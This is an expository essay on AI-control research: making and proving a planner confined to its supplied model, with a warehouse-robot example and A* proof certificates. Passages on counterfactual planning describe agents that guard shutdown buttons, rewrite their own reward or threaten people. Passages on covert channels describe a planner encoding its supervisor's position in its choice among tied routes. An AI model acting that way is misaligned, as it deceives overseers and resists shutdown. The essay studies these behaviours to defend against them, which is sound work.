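# Verifying that a planner reasons only within its supplied model

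## Planners, supplied models and the case for confinement

Automated planning is the part of artificial intelligence concerned with choosing actions in advance. A planner is a program that takes a formal description of the starting situation, the possible states, the available actions and their effects, and the goal. It returns a sequence of actions that leads to the goal, preferably an efficient one. Delivery firms use planners to route vans, and space agencies use them to schedule telescope time. The description given to a planner is its supplied model, which always contains far less detail than the part of the world it represents.

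The supplied model's small scope is a nuisance for most users, because a plan can fail on anything the model leaves out. Some safety researchers want to use this limitation. Confinement is the property that a planner reasons only within its supplied model. If it holds, designers can prevent even a very capable planner from reasoning about certain things, such as the people who supervise it or the computer it runs on, by leaving them out of the model.

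### A warehouse robot on a grid

For example, a robot might have to drive across a warehouse floor to a packing station. Its model divides the floor into a grid of five columns and four rows, and the number in each cell is the penalty for entering it.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Row 3 | 1 | 1 | shelf | 1 | 1 |
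| Row 2 | 1 | 1 | shelf | 1 | 1 |
| Row 1 | 1 (start) | 1 | 9 (steep ramp) | 1 | 1 (goal) |

A state is the cell the robot occupies. Shelves fill two of the grid's twenty cells, so the model has 18 states. Each of the four actions moves the robot one cell up, down, left or right, and the model permits no move off the grid or into a shelf.

A plan is a list of actions. Driving straight along the bottom row takes four moves, with a total cost of 1 + 9 + 1 + 1 = 12. Going up, over the shelves and down again takes ten moves, but the total cost is only 10. Sixteen routes tie at this cost, because the robot can change columns at any of four heights on each side of the shelves, and the model gives no basis for preferring one of them.

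*SafeInferCom* (2026), a study of robots that plan with language models, defines a planning problem as a domain (which actions exist, when they apply and what they do), an initial state s₀, a goal condition and, optionally, safety constraints. A plan a₁, a₂, …, aₙ produces a trajectory of states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ. The plan is valid if every action applies in the state where it occurs, the trajectory breaks no constraint and the plan achieves the goal. Engineers commonly write such problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, and standard programs can check whether a plan is valid under a PDDL model.

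The real warehouse has a network, a power supply and people, including a supervisor with a stop switch. The planner's model includes none of these, so no state represents them and no action in the model changes them.

### Four kinds of planner

Explicit search generates states from the supplied model one by one and compares the results. It lists the two cells the robot can reach from the start cell, then the neighbours of those cells, and keeps the best known route to each until it has confirmed the best route to the goal. With only 18 states, a person can follow the whole run on paper.

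Search guided by a neural network works the same way, except that the network estimates how promising each state is and the search explores the most promising ones first. The strongest Go programs search this way because Go has far too many positions to enumerate.

An amortized planner is a network trained to give the answer a search would have computed in one or a few passes of the network. After training on many solved grids, it outputs a move such as "up" for a new grid, without producing a list of generated states to inspect.

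Planners built on pretrained language models start from a network trained on a large part of the public internet, so they have information about warehouses, supervisors and stop switches before anyone supplies a model. They receive the grid as text and either write out a route or write a program that searches for one.

### Why leave the supervisor out

To plan a deception, a planner has to rank one action above another because of what the supervisor will come to believe. A planner confined to the warehouse model cannot do this, because it compares only sequences of up, down, left and right moves and scores each by the sum of its entry costs. Two routes with the same cost get the same score, even if they would leave the supervisor with quite different impressions. More computing power does not change the scoring, so a planner a billion times faster still returns a route of cost 10. Similarly,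 chess programs play far better than any human, but they search only chess moves, so bribing an arbiter is never among the options they compare.

Versions of this idea have existed for a while. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* quotes Holden Karnofsky's example of Google Maps, which Karnofsky regarded as a tool that displays information for a person to use or discard, rather than an agent that acts to maximize something. Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a machine-learning version called STEM AI. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would also use transparency tools to confirm that its reasoning stays within that sandbox, because Hubinger did not trust the choice of problems alone to keep it there.

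### Counterfactual planning

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) uses deliberate inaccuracy as a design method. Holtman uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean hypothetical systems that match or exceed humans at general problem solving. The method describes each agent with two diagrams, one of a learning world and one of a planning world. The agent really acts and gathers observations in the learning world, where a machine-learning system uses the recorded observations to produce a function L that predicts what each action will do. The planning world is a simulation that the agent builds from L, the current state s and a reward function R. At every time step, the agent finds the policy π* that maximizes expected discounted reward in the simulation, E[Σ γᵗRₜ], where γ is a discount factor that can make later rewards count for less. It then performs the action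 π*(s) in the learning world.

If the planning world is as accurate as L allows, this is ordinary planning with a learned model. Designers create a counterfactual planner by deliberately altering the planning world.

Holtman's emergency stop illustrates the idea. The real agent switches from "go" mode to "stop" mode when somebody presses a button, when it has run for more than a set number of steps, or when its expected reward exceeds a ceiling, which Holtman treats as a sign of a dangerous growth in power. After that, it does nothing. The planning world has no such mode. People there may press the button, but the simulated agent carries on, so a policy gains nothing directly by guarding the button. The real agent copies the simulated agent's actions, so it has no direct incentive to guard the real button either.

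Another design concerns a terminal through which people can correct the agent's reward function. Suppose the function counts paperclips, and the agent can either make ten of them or use its actuators to type in a new function that gives a reward of 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ per step. With an accurate planning world, the agent types in the new function, because it gives up a reward of ten now for 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ one step later. Holtman changes the planning world so that the initial reward function also scores all later steps. In that world the new function never takes effect, so both actions lead to the same reward on the next step, and making paperclips yields ten more in total.

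Unlike the warehouse model, these planning worlds still contain people. Holtman disconnects the button from the agent but keeps the supervisor, and acknowledges that this can lead to trouble. An agent with a reward for paperclips might calculate that threatening people raises output, and that threats work better once it has blocked access to the button. In simulations from Holtman's earlier work, the modelled people ended up physically attacking the agent because their input terminal did not work in the planning world. None of this can happen in the warehouse model, which has 18 cells, four moves and no people. Leaving people out of the model prevents more problems than disconnecting the button, but it limits the planner to tasks that somebody can specify without mentioning people. It also requires knowing what the model contains, and Holtman warns that an accurate learned planning world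 may come to describe the agent's own hardware.

### Effects that nobody planned

The obvious objection is that the robot drives through a real building. Suppose a worker usually stands at the top of column 3, in the gap above the shelves. All sixteen optimal routes cross that cell. The planner has no representation of workers, so the robot runs into this one.

Defenders of confinement can accept this, because confinement limits what the planner aims at, not everything its actions cause. That limit is still useful in practice, since the planner won't work around measures that prevent a harm it isn't aiming at. If the supervisor puts up a barrier, the robot stops at it, and the planner doesn't look for a way to get it removed. Somebody who watches the robot for a day will see the collision course, because the planner has no motive to behave differently under observation. Ordinary safety engineering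 handles such hazards fairly well.

Unintended effects can still be frequent. An optimizer gives no weight to effects its model omits, so here it sends the robot through the worker's cell on every trip. Holtman lists a related failure, in which the learned model gets a detail wrong and an action that is optimal in the planning world damages a safety interlock in the real one. An agent whose objective does not depend on the signal from its terminal may also dismantle the terminal for scrap metal. Holtman concludes that no available technique provably reduces such risks to zero, and recommends several redundant safeguards. Checking the plan against the same model does not help either. *SafeInferCom* states that its plan checker does not cover omissions in the symbolic model or failures in physical execution.

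The strength of the reply therefore depends on the task. For a slow robot with a bumper, it is worth accepting some collisions to remove the possibility of scheming. But for a planner that designs a chemical plant, side effects missing from the model could be more dangerous than scheming.

### A wider model for the verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes judging an AI system by its effects, using a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, and the specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The strongest form of guarantee is a proof certificate that a simple program can check. The definition also requires the world model to cover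 every potential future effect relevant to the specification and to err on the side of caution where feasible.

That demand is in tension with confinement, because a specification that forbids injuring people requires a world model that contains people. The two are compatible if the planner uses a narrow model to find the route and the verifier uses a wide one to approve it. The framework allows this because it does not prescribe how developers produce the core AI system or what containment they put around it.

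Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour as nondeterministic, so the wide model needs no theory of the worker's mind. The model specifies a set of things a person might do, and the verifier must approve the plan for all of them. In the warehouse, the worker might step into any free neighbouring cell at any moment, and the verifier would reject a route on which some sequence of steps ends in a collision. The guarantee depends on the model's accuracy, but designers can sometimes quantify the effect of errors. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 1%, a property proved for a ten-move route holds with probability at least about 90%.

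The paper also contains its own confinement argument. Proofs of this kind take a great deal of expert labour, which the authors hope AI can supply. They consider an agent that interacts only with a formal theorem prover and can only add to a library of proved facts. They think its potential for seeking power would be limited because it would never encounter an action with much influence on the real world and would know little beyond mathematics and computer science. However, their outline of the training process assumes language models with access to a retrieval system. Language models usually know a good deal about other subjects, so the claim that the agent would know little about them needs evidence.

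Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been funding work towards such a system. Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI* (2024) proposed a "gatekeeper", in which frontier models help experts write an auditable world model and specification, search for proofs, and train a controller network that is easy to verify. In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple wrote in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he would probably have selected no team, because he expected general frontier models to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway.

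Nora Ammann then took over as director. In the revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann reports moving £18 million from machine learning to tools for modelling and proof, and judges timely international agreement on a gatekeeper less likely than before. Cybersecurity is now the first field of application. According to ARIA's web page for the programme, *Safeguarded AI*, the budget is £59 million, eight projects share £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that production software and hardware are secure, and a planned second call for physical applications will not go ahead. The programme ends in 2027. Ammann still lists planning tools whose recommendations carry guarantees relative to a formal model as something to attempt once the modelling and proof tools mature.

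### The missing premise

Other researchers are working on models that people can inspect. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that agents should learn models open to formal analysis, so that planning and verification can proceed together. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) keeps the world model as a readable program, separate from the planner, so that an engineer can replace the planner without changing the model. An auditor can read such a program to learn what the planner received, but this does not show whether the planner used anything else.

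*Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) describes a language-model agent that plays unfamiliar puzzle games by writing a program that simulates the game and planning inside the simulation. An executor then carries out the plan in the real game, compares each predicted frame with the observed one and halts at the first mismatch. The agent writes the model itself, so the model is not strictly a supplied one, but the arrangement closely resembles confinement. However, the agent also has direct access to the game and can bypass the executor at any time, which only its instructions forbid.

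The safety argument for the warehouse depends on a similar premise, that the planner works only from 18 cells, their costs and a goal. Somebody has to verify this, and to do so they need to know exactly what to check.

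## Three properties that "staying inside the model" can mean

The claim that a planner reasons only within its model can mean three different things, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

Validity confinement holds if every step used to justify the plan is valid under the supplied model. In the warehouse, these steps include the moves and any claims about them, such as "this route costs 10" or "no cheaper route exists". A single invalid step refutes it, such as sending the robot through a shelf or reporting a cost of 9 for a route whose penalties add up to 10. Anyone with the model and the output can find such an error.

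Information confinement holds if the choice of plan carries no information about the world beyond what the supplied model contains. A single plan can't refute this, so the test needs two situations that have the same model but differ in one fact outside it, such as whether the supervisor is standing at the east or west door. If the planner returns different routes, and chance doesn't explain the difference, the route carries information about where the supervisor is standing.

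Representation confinement holds if the planner has no internal representation of things outside the supplied model, whether or not it uses them. Researchers look for such representations in a neural network with a probe, a small classifier trained to detect a given concept from the network's internal activations. Suppose a probe on the warehouse network predicts where workers stand in real buildings. This is weak evidence that the network represents workers, because people tend to stand in the gaps between shelves and the probe may be predicting their positions from the grid alone. A fairer test applies the same kind of probe to a second network that learned from data no worker could have influenced. If the probe does clearly better on the first network, representation confinement has failed.

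### Planners with one property and not another

Four imaginary planners for the warehouse show that the properties come apart.

| Planner | Validity | Information | Representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search that breaks ties by the supervisor's position | holds | fails | fails |
| Search that mistakes shelves for open floor | fails | holds | holds |
| Language model behind a strict filter | holds | holds | fails |
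| Search whose move order an engineer chose to suit the building | holds | fails | holds |

The tie-breaking planner exploits the sixteen routes that share the lowest cost of 10. It could number the routes and the supervisor's sixteen possible zones, then choose the route whose number matches the supervisor's current zone. Each plan would reveal log₂ 16 = 4 bits of information and could still be proved optimal.

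The planner that mistakes shelves for open floor returns a six-move route through a shelf. The route is invalid under the model, but it depends only on the model, so it contains no information about the rest of the building.

The language model has learned a lot about supervisors. A small program that runs after it computes the alphabetically first of the optimal routes (right, up three times, right twice, down three times, right) and discards any other route the language model proposes. The robot therefore always receives the same route for this grid, whatever the language model contains.

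In the last case, an engineer knows that forklifts crowd the bottom of column 2, so she makes the search try "up" before "right". The program contains only an ordering of four direction words and doesn't mention forklifts. If the forklifts had been elsewhere, she would have chosen another order, and the robot would have taken another route.

The argument that a confined planner cannot scheme depends mainly on information confinement. A planner that adapts its route to the supervisor may be deceiving the supervisor, even if the route is optimal. Representation confinement adds a margin of safety because somebody may later remove the filter.

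### Lampson's confinement problem

Computer security researchers have worked on a similar problem for half a century. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program on private data. The program can harm the customer by giving wrong results or by leaking the data to the program's owner. Wrong results leave evidence the customer can use to complain, but a leak usually leaves none. Failures of validity and information confinement differ in the same way.

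Lampson listed ways the program could leak data. It can remember the data until its owner calls it, write the data to a file or send it in a message. It can also encode data in the bill for its services, which the owner has to see. If the system refuses to open a file that is already in use, one program can signal a bit by holding the file open, and another can read the bit by trying to open it. The program can also vary how heavily it uses the machine while a second program measures the slowdown. Lampson called this last kind a covert channel, meaning one that nobody intended for communication.

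For a planner, the concern is information leaking from the world into the plan, rather than leaking out, but the channels are much the same. The choice among sixteen routes is, like the bill, a legitimate output that can carry a hidden message. A time limit creates a covert channel. If the planner returns the best route it has found after one second, it searches less when the machine is busy, so its route can depend on what else the machine is doing.

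Lampson proposed that the caller determine everything the program puts into such channels and that the operating system enforce the caller's choice. The warehouse's designers can do this by fixing the tie-breaking rule and limiting the search by number of states instead of by seconds. The state limit resembles Steven Lipner's 1975 idea of giving each program a virtual clock that depends only on its own activity, as summarized in Purdue University's *Nondeducibility, Confinement & Covert Channels*. Lipner expected closing covert channels to be very difficult, and perhaps impossible on shared hardware. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method would find every channel in even a moderately complex system. If some leakage is tolerable, limiting how much a channel can carry is easier.

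### Noninterference

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, gave the idea an exact form that does not require a list of channels. One group of users does not interfere with another if deleting all the first group's commands from the history never changes what the second group sees. For a planner P, the world outside the model plays the part of the first group and the reader of the plan plays the second. Writing M for the supplied model and W and W′ for two possible states of everything outside it, the condition is

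P(M, W) = P(M, W′) for every M, W and W′.

Holding M fixed matters because the model describes part of the world. If somebody moves a shelf and updates the model, the route should change.

A planner that makes random choices needs a probabilistic version. In *Security Models and Information Flow*, McLean required that secret events add nothing to what the public history already reveals about the next public output. For the planner, this means p(plan | M, W) = p(plan | M). Keeping every route possible in every world is not enough. Suppose a planner takes one route 99% of the time when the supervisor is at the east door, and a different one 99% of the time when the supervisor is at the west door. An observer who sees a single route can't rule out either door, but can guess the right one almost every time.

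McLean also warned that correlation alone does not establish a leak. If the supervisor reads the model, predicts the route and steps out of the way, the supervisor's position will correlate with the route even though no information about the supervisor reached the planner. Testing for a leak therefore requires deliberately changing the outside fact and checking whether the plan changes with it.

Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, explain why ordinary program verification can miss such failures. Most specifications define which individual runs are acceptable, but noninterference concerns the relation between runs. In their example, a system chooses freely whether to output 0, 1 or a secret bit, so its set of possible outputs does not depend on the secret. A programmer may then narrow the choice, as software development normally allows, so that the system always outputs the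 secret. "Return any cheapest route" has the same weakness, because a planner can meet that specification while using the supervisor's position to choose among the cheapest routes.

Verifiers can often work around this by running two copies of a program side by side. For a planner without randomness, both copies receive the same M but different outside facts, and the verifier proves that their outputs never differ. Finkbeiner (2025) explains in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* that algorithms can decide observational determinism, a property of this kind, for any system with finitely many states.

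It is also possible to avoid comparing whole runs. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, restates a theorem of Goguen and Meseguer that reduces the proof to conditions on single steps. In the planner's case, the verifier first marks the part of the computer's memory that may influence the plan. Then the verifier shows that:

- the output depends only on the marked part;
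- if two states agree on the marked part, they still agree on it after the planner takes the same step in both;
- events outside the model never change the marked part.

Noninterference then holds for runs of any length. An engineer can realistically attempt this for a short search program.

### Extending the comparison to training

A trained network can satisfy the definition far too easily. Suppose developers freeze the network's weights, the numbers set by training, and give it no input except M. Its output then depends only on M, so changing the supervisor's position while the network runs does not affect the output. This would be true even if all of the network's training had been about supervisors.

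In 1990, McLean pointed out that noninterference, for ordinary software, assumes the programs are already in place and counts only the data they receive as input. McLean fixed this by counting programs as input too. A network's weights act as its program, and training produces them, so the comparison has to start before training.

Suppose a firm trains two planner networks on logs of human drivers, each from a different building. In the first building, the supervisor's desk is beside column 1, so drivers turn right out of that column immediately. In the second, the desk is beside column 2, so drivers go up column 1 first. The firm then gives both networks the same grid, which shows no desks. The first network outputs "right, up, up, up…" and the second outputs "up, up, up, right…". Both routes cost 10 and both networks compute them from M alone, but each route reveals where the desk was.

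The stronger condition is therefore that weights learned in world W and weights learned in world W′ yield the same distribution of plans for the same M. Let D(W) be the training data that world W would produce, T the training program, r its random choices and f the resulting planner. For every model M and plan p,

Pr[f(M, T(D(W), r)) = p] = Pr[f(M, T(D(W′), r)) = p].

The probabilities are necessary because training is random. If random choices alone make half of all networks go right first and the other half go up first, two networks trained in the same building will disagree half the time. One disagreement between networks trained in different buildings then proves nothing, and a proper test needs many training runs in each building.

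Privacy researchers already use definitions of this form. *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture* (Tiwari, Gururangan et al., 2023) divides training data into domains and specifies which ones each user may see. Models trained on any two datasets that match in the permitted domains must have the same output distribution for every query. The definition also covers when the model stops generating, so a planner that met it could not signal through its decision to give up. *Rethinking Privacy in Machine Learning Pipelines from an Information Flow Control Perspective* (Wutschitz, Köpf et al., 2023) relates a similar definition to differential privacy, a standard that limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any output. If everyone may see the data they contribute, noninterference equals differential privacy with the permitted change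 set to zero.

These definitions compare datasets, which is not quite the same as comparing worlds. *Risk-Aware Output Control* shows why the difference matters.

*Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes an image model that produced pictures of SpongeBob although its carefully selected training images contained none. It also cites language models that had "unlearned" the Harry Potter novels but could still infer much of the story from sources such as Wikipedia. Similarly, the drivers' routes still bend around the supervisor's desk after every record that mentions it is deleted. The test therefore has to change the desk's position and everything in the data that depends on it.

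The result also depends on which worlds the test compares. Moving desks shows only whether the planner uses the desks' positions. Testing whether it uses the general fact that people overlook slow robots would require a world where people notice them. Nobody can collect data there, so the evidence has to come from simulation or from an argument about the data's origin. If a program generates random grids and an exact search solves them under a fixed tie-breaking rule, the data are the same in either world, so the condition holds and no retraining is needed to show it. The developers' choices can still let in information about the real world, for example if they keep whichever network does best in the real warehouse. When the data differ between worlds, developers can try to bound how much information about the world the data carry.

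### Checking the answer, the process and the contents

A check of the result tests whether the plan follows from the model. The plan's origin is irrelevant, as it is for a mathematical proof. A proof certificate is therefore good evidence that the plan is valid, even if nobody trusts the planner, but it normally shows nothing about why the planner chose this route from the sixteen.

An exception is a task that permits only one answer, such as the alphabetically first of the cheapest routes. If a checker confirms that answer, the planner can't have encoded a message in it, though it could still signal by answering late or not at all.

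A machine learning model can also perform well when the process that produced it was corrupt. *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (2017) showed that malicious training code can produce models that score well on standard accuracy measures while leaking a significant amount of their training data. The attack worked even when the attacker could only query the model. The paper recommends that data holders demand to see the training code.

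Checking the process means establishing what went into the plan, including what went into the weights. *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes a cryptographic record of a training run. The trainer can add entries to the record, but no one can remove them. A verifier can use it to check whether training included a particular piece of data, which could expose a firm that secretly added drivers' logs to its synthetic grids. The record would not show whether the declared data already carried information about the desk, so someone has to work that out separately.

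Even a clean record of this kind doesn't establish what a network contains, and tests of behaviour are a poor substitute. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) studied small networks from which researchers had tried to remove a skill. One constructed edit passed tests at 40,401 points, but a solver, a program that reasons about all possible inputs at once, found an input on which the skill survived. Ordinary training produced three more such cases among 160 models, with the skill surviving in a region so small that two million random inputs missed it. The paper proves that no finite set of tests can certify removal.

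Proof that a skill has been removed also doesn't guarantee that the forbidden input has no effect. In a deliberately tangled network, the solver certified the removal, yet the forbidden input could still shift the output by up to 10 units, down from 63 before the edit. These were toy networks with a precisely defined skill. "Knows about supervisors" is much harder to define, so representation confinement is the hardest of the three properties to establish.

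### What every check has to trust

Every check takes some things for granted. Goguen and Meseguer pointed out that proving a design secure is not enough, because somebody also has to verify that the code follows the design, down to its handling of interrupts and memory. For a planner, the trusted parts are:

- The model text. If an engineer types the ramp's penalty as 1 instead of 9, the straight route costs 4 and passes every validity check. The text can also carry outside information. A search program treats a cell named "gap_where_workers_stand" as an arbitrary label, but a language model can read it.
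- The parser, which turns the text into data. A faulty parser might skip the word "shelf" and shift the rest of the row to the left, opening a path through column 3. If the checker uses the same parser, it approves the path.
- The checker. A bug here can let an invalid plan through, so a short checker that people can read is better than a long one.
- The hardware and operating system. They have to run the code correctly and keep outside data away from the planner. Rounding matters as well: in standard computer arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 comes out slightly larger than 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1, so the order of addition can decide a tie.
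- The training record, for any claim about how a network got its weights.

Mathematical guarantees about networks depend on the same parts. *Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* (2026) proves noninterference for changes that separate parties make to one network's weights, but assumes that every input is correctly encoded and that arithmetic is exact. The paper therefore treats its experiments as acceptance checks, where a failure would point to a fault in the implementation rather than in the theorem.

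## What can be audited when the planner searches explicitly

Explicit search is the easiest kind of planning to audit, because the program generates every state from the supplied model and can record each one. Planners that guarantee an optimal plan most often use A*, a search algorithm from 1968. If the warehouse is small enough, a person can read the record of a whole run.

### A* on six cells

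The warehouse below has three columns and two rows. As before, the number in each cell is the penalty for entering it.

| | Column A | Column B | Column C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Row 1 | 1 (start) | 9 (steep ramp) | 1 (goal) |

A* keeps an open list of the cells it has reached but not yet explored. For each cell it stores the cost so far (the lowest known cost of reaching it from the start) and an estimate of the remaining cost to the goal. The estimate comes from a function called the heuristic, which in this example counts the moves to the goal as if the floor were empty. Every move costs at least 1, so the count never exceeds the true remaining cost. A heuristic that never overestimates is called admissible.

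At each step, A* removes from its list the cell with the lowest sum of cost so far and estimated remaining cost. It then expands that cell by generating every cell one move away and adding the new ones to the list.

| Step | Cell taken off the list | Cost so far + estimate | Cells added to the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1 | 0 + 2 = 2 | A2 (1 + 3 = 4), B1 (9 + 1 = 10) |
| 2 | A2 | 1 + 3 = 4 | B2 (2 + 2 = 4) |
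| 3 | B2 | 2 + 2 = 4 | C2 (3 + 1 = 4) |
| 4 | C2 | 3 + 1 = 4 | C1 (4 + 0 = 4) |
| 5 | C1 | 4 + 0 = 4 | none, because C1 is the goal |

The search stops when it takes the goal off the list. The plan is up, right, right, down, and it costs 4. The ramp is still on the list with a sum of 10, so no route over it can cost less than 10 and the search never needs to expand it.

### Replaying the log

An auditor who has the model and the log can check that:

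- each expansion covers every legal move from the cell and no others;
- each cost equals the previous cell's cost plus the penalty in the model;
- each move the planner discarded led to a cell it had already reached at least as cheaply (in step 3, for example, it drops a way onto the ramp that costs 11, because it already has one that costs 9);
- each cell taken off the list had the lowest sum at that moment.

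Suppose a bug makes the planner overlook the move "up" from the start, A1. It then returns a route over the ramp and reports 10 as the lowest possible cost. A plan validator, a program that carries out the plan in the model, accepts this route because every move is legal. The error is visible in the log, which contains only one move from A1 although the model allows two.

The estimates are harder to check. If the heuristic wrongly gives 12 for A2, the sum there is 13, so A* expands the ramp first, reaches the goal with a sum of 10 and stops. Every move, cost and comparison in that log is correct, but the plan costs 10 instead of 4. To rule this out, the auditor needs a proof that the heuristic never overestimates. The proof takes one line for a heuristic that counts moves on an empty floor, but is much harder to produce for a trained network.

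The log also contains choices that the model does not settle. When two cells have the same sum, A* may expand either one first, and when two equally good routes lead into a cell, it may keep either. In the full warehouse of the earlier sections, these choices determine which of the sixteen optimal routes the robot takes. An auditor can check them only if the designers fixed a tie-breaking rule in advance. With such a rule and no randomness, the auditor can also rerun the planner on a clean machine that holds only the program and the model. If the rerun produces the same route, the program and the model were enough to determine it. However, rerunning takes as long as the original search and repeats any bug.

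### Certifying algorithms

To replay a log, an auditor has to understand the planner's algorithm and repeat much of its work. A certifying algorithm avoids this by outputting, with each answer, a certificate proving that the answer is correct, which a much simpler independent program can check.

Certificates are routine in some neighbouring fields. Since 2013, the main competition for SAT solvers, which look for values that make a logical formula true, has required a certificate whenever a solver reports that no such values exist. A competition for checking computer hardware introduced a similar rule in 2024, and *A Comparison of Unsolvability Certificates in Planning and Model Checking* (Helmert and Schindler, 2026) describes the results. Checking the certificates usually took a fraction of the time the solvers had needed, and 21 certificates turned out to be invalid. An invalid certificate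 leaves the answer unsupported but doesn't prove it wrong. Even with the new rule, the competition had significantly more participants than before.

A planner can claim that its plan works, that no plan exists, or that no plan has a lower cost. The plan itself certifies the first claim, because a validator can execute it. The other two claims are harder to check because they cover every possible plan, and the number of states usually grows exponentially with the length of the model's description. For example, twenty doors that can each be open or shut have about a million combinations.

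In *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning*, Eriksson, Röger and Helmert (2017) present a certificate for the claim that no plan exists. It describes a set of states that contains the start, contains no goal state, and has no action leading out of it. If shelves filled both cells of column B, "column A" would be such a certificate, and it would be just as short if column A had a thousand cells. The team added certificates to an existing planner and wrote a separate checker. In their experiments, the overhead of producing certificates was tolerable and checking them was feasible. Eriksson's thesis (2019) adds a second method, which proves step by step that more and more states cannot be part of any solution, until these include either the start or every goal state.

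### Proving that no cheaper plan exists

*Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (Dold, Helmert and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to costs. Its lower-bound certificate proves that no plan has a cost below B. If a validator has confirmed a plan of cost B, that plan is optimal.

The certificate is about pairs of a state and the cost spent to reach it. It contains an invariant φ, a property of such pairs that every action preserves, and proofs of three lemmas:

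- Initial state lemma: φ holds for the initial state at cost 0.
- Inductivity lemma: if φ holds for a state s at cost c, and an action leads from s to s′, then φ holds for s′ at cost c + cost(action).
- Goal lemma: if φ holds for a goal state at cost c, then c ≥ B.

Any plan starts with a pair that has the property, and each action preserves the property, so the plan's final pair has it too. That pair contains a goal state, so the plan costs at least B.

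In the six-cell warehouse, B is 4, and φ can be written as a minimum cost for each cell. The property holds for a cell at cost c if c is at least that cell's number in this table.

| Cell | A1 | A2 | B2 | C2 | C1 | B1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum cost | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

The start A1 has a minimum of 0, which gives the initial state lemma. The goal C1 has a minimum of 4, which gives the goal lemma. For inductivity, a checker confirms for each of the 14 legal moves that the first cell's minimum plus the penalty for entering the second cell is at least the second cell's minimum. The move from A2 to B2 passes because 1 + 1 ≥ 2, and the move from B1 to C1 passes because 3 + 1 ≥ 4. All 14 moves pass, so no plan has a total penalty below 4.

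The first five numbers are the costs at which A* took those cells off the list. It never expanded the ramp, so the last number comes from the heuristic. The goal is at least one move from the ramp, so a robot that reaches the ramp at a cost of 3 can't finish at a total cost below 4. No path reaches the ramp at a cost below 9, but this doesn't matter because φ may also hold for pairs that never occur.

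The buggy planner that overlooked "up" could not produce a certificate for its claim that 10 is the lowest cost. The certificate would have to give the goal a minimum of 10. But the start's minimum is 0, so inductivity limits the minimum to 1 for A2, 2 for B2, 3 for C2 and 4 for the goal.

### The proof format

Real planning problems have too many states for a table, so Dold and colleagues write everything as pseudo-Boolean constraints, which are inequalities such as 2x + 3y ≥ 3 whose variables are each 0 or 1. Their planning problems are in STRIPS, a simple format in which a state is a list of yes-or-no facts, and each action has preconditions, facts it makes true, facts it makes false, and a cost. The warehouse needs six facts, one for each cell the robot might be in. The cost so far is a binary number with digits c₀, c₁ and c₂, so "the cost is at least 3" becomes c₀ + 2c₁ + 4c₂ ≥ 3.

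Each time A* takes a state off the open list, it writes a constraint to the log. The one for A2 defines a new variable r that equals 1 exactly when

A2 + (1 − A1) + (1 − B1) + (1 − B2) + (1 − C1) + (1 − C2) + [cost ≥ 1] ≥ 7.

Each of the seven terms is 0 or 1, so r is 1 only if the robot is in A2 and no other cell, and has spent at least 1. The invariant φ holds if at least one of the variables for explored states is 1, or if the heuristic can rule out a cheaper plan.

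The heuristic therefore has to supply its own proofs. In the example, the invariant is that the cost so far plus the estimate is at least 4. Each move costs at least 1 and lowers the estimate by at most 1, so the sum never falls. At the goal the estimate is 0, so the cost alone must be at least 4. Dold and colleagues work out such proofs for two standard heuristics, pattern databases and hᵐᵃˣ. A pattern database ignores some of the facts, solves the simplified problem completely and stores the distances. hᵐᵃˣ assumes that actions never make a fact false, and takes the cost of achieving several facts to be the cost of the most expensive one.

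A proof consists of small steps. A step may add multiples of earlier constraints, or divide a constraint and round up. For example, 2x + 2y ≥ 1 implies x + y ≥ 1 because x and y are whole numbers. The checker may also assume that a constraint is false and follow the forced values until they contradict each other. VeriPB, a checker that researchers already use for many other optimization problems, handles all of these steps. The checker relies only on these rules, even though the planner relies on the correctness of A* to produce the proof.

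Dold and colleagues prove that logging slows A* by at most a constant factor, provided that generating the heuristic's proofs also slows the heuristic by at most a constant factor. They ran no experiments, so their paper doesn't show how large the factor is in practice. The closest measurement comes from another field. *Certifying Pareto Optimality in Multi-Objective Maximum Satisfiability* added VeriPB logging to a solver for problems with several competing objectives and found an average overhead of 14% to 29%, depending on the method. The overhead in planning may differ because A* has to log every state it expands, and it can expand a very large number of them.

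*Formalization of Lower-Bound Certificates for Optimal Classical Planning* (Traytel, 2026) rebuilds the theory of these certificates in Isabelle, a proof assistant, which is a program that checks mathematical proofs. It proves that a valid certificate implies the lower bound, and that a finished A* run yields a valid certificate with either of the two heuristics. It does not cover the certificates' length. Language models wrote much of the formal text, but nobody has to trust them, because Isabelle checks every step.

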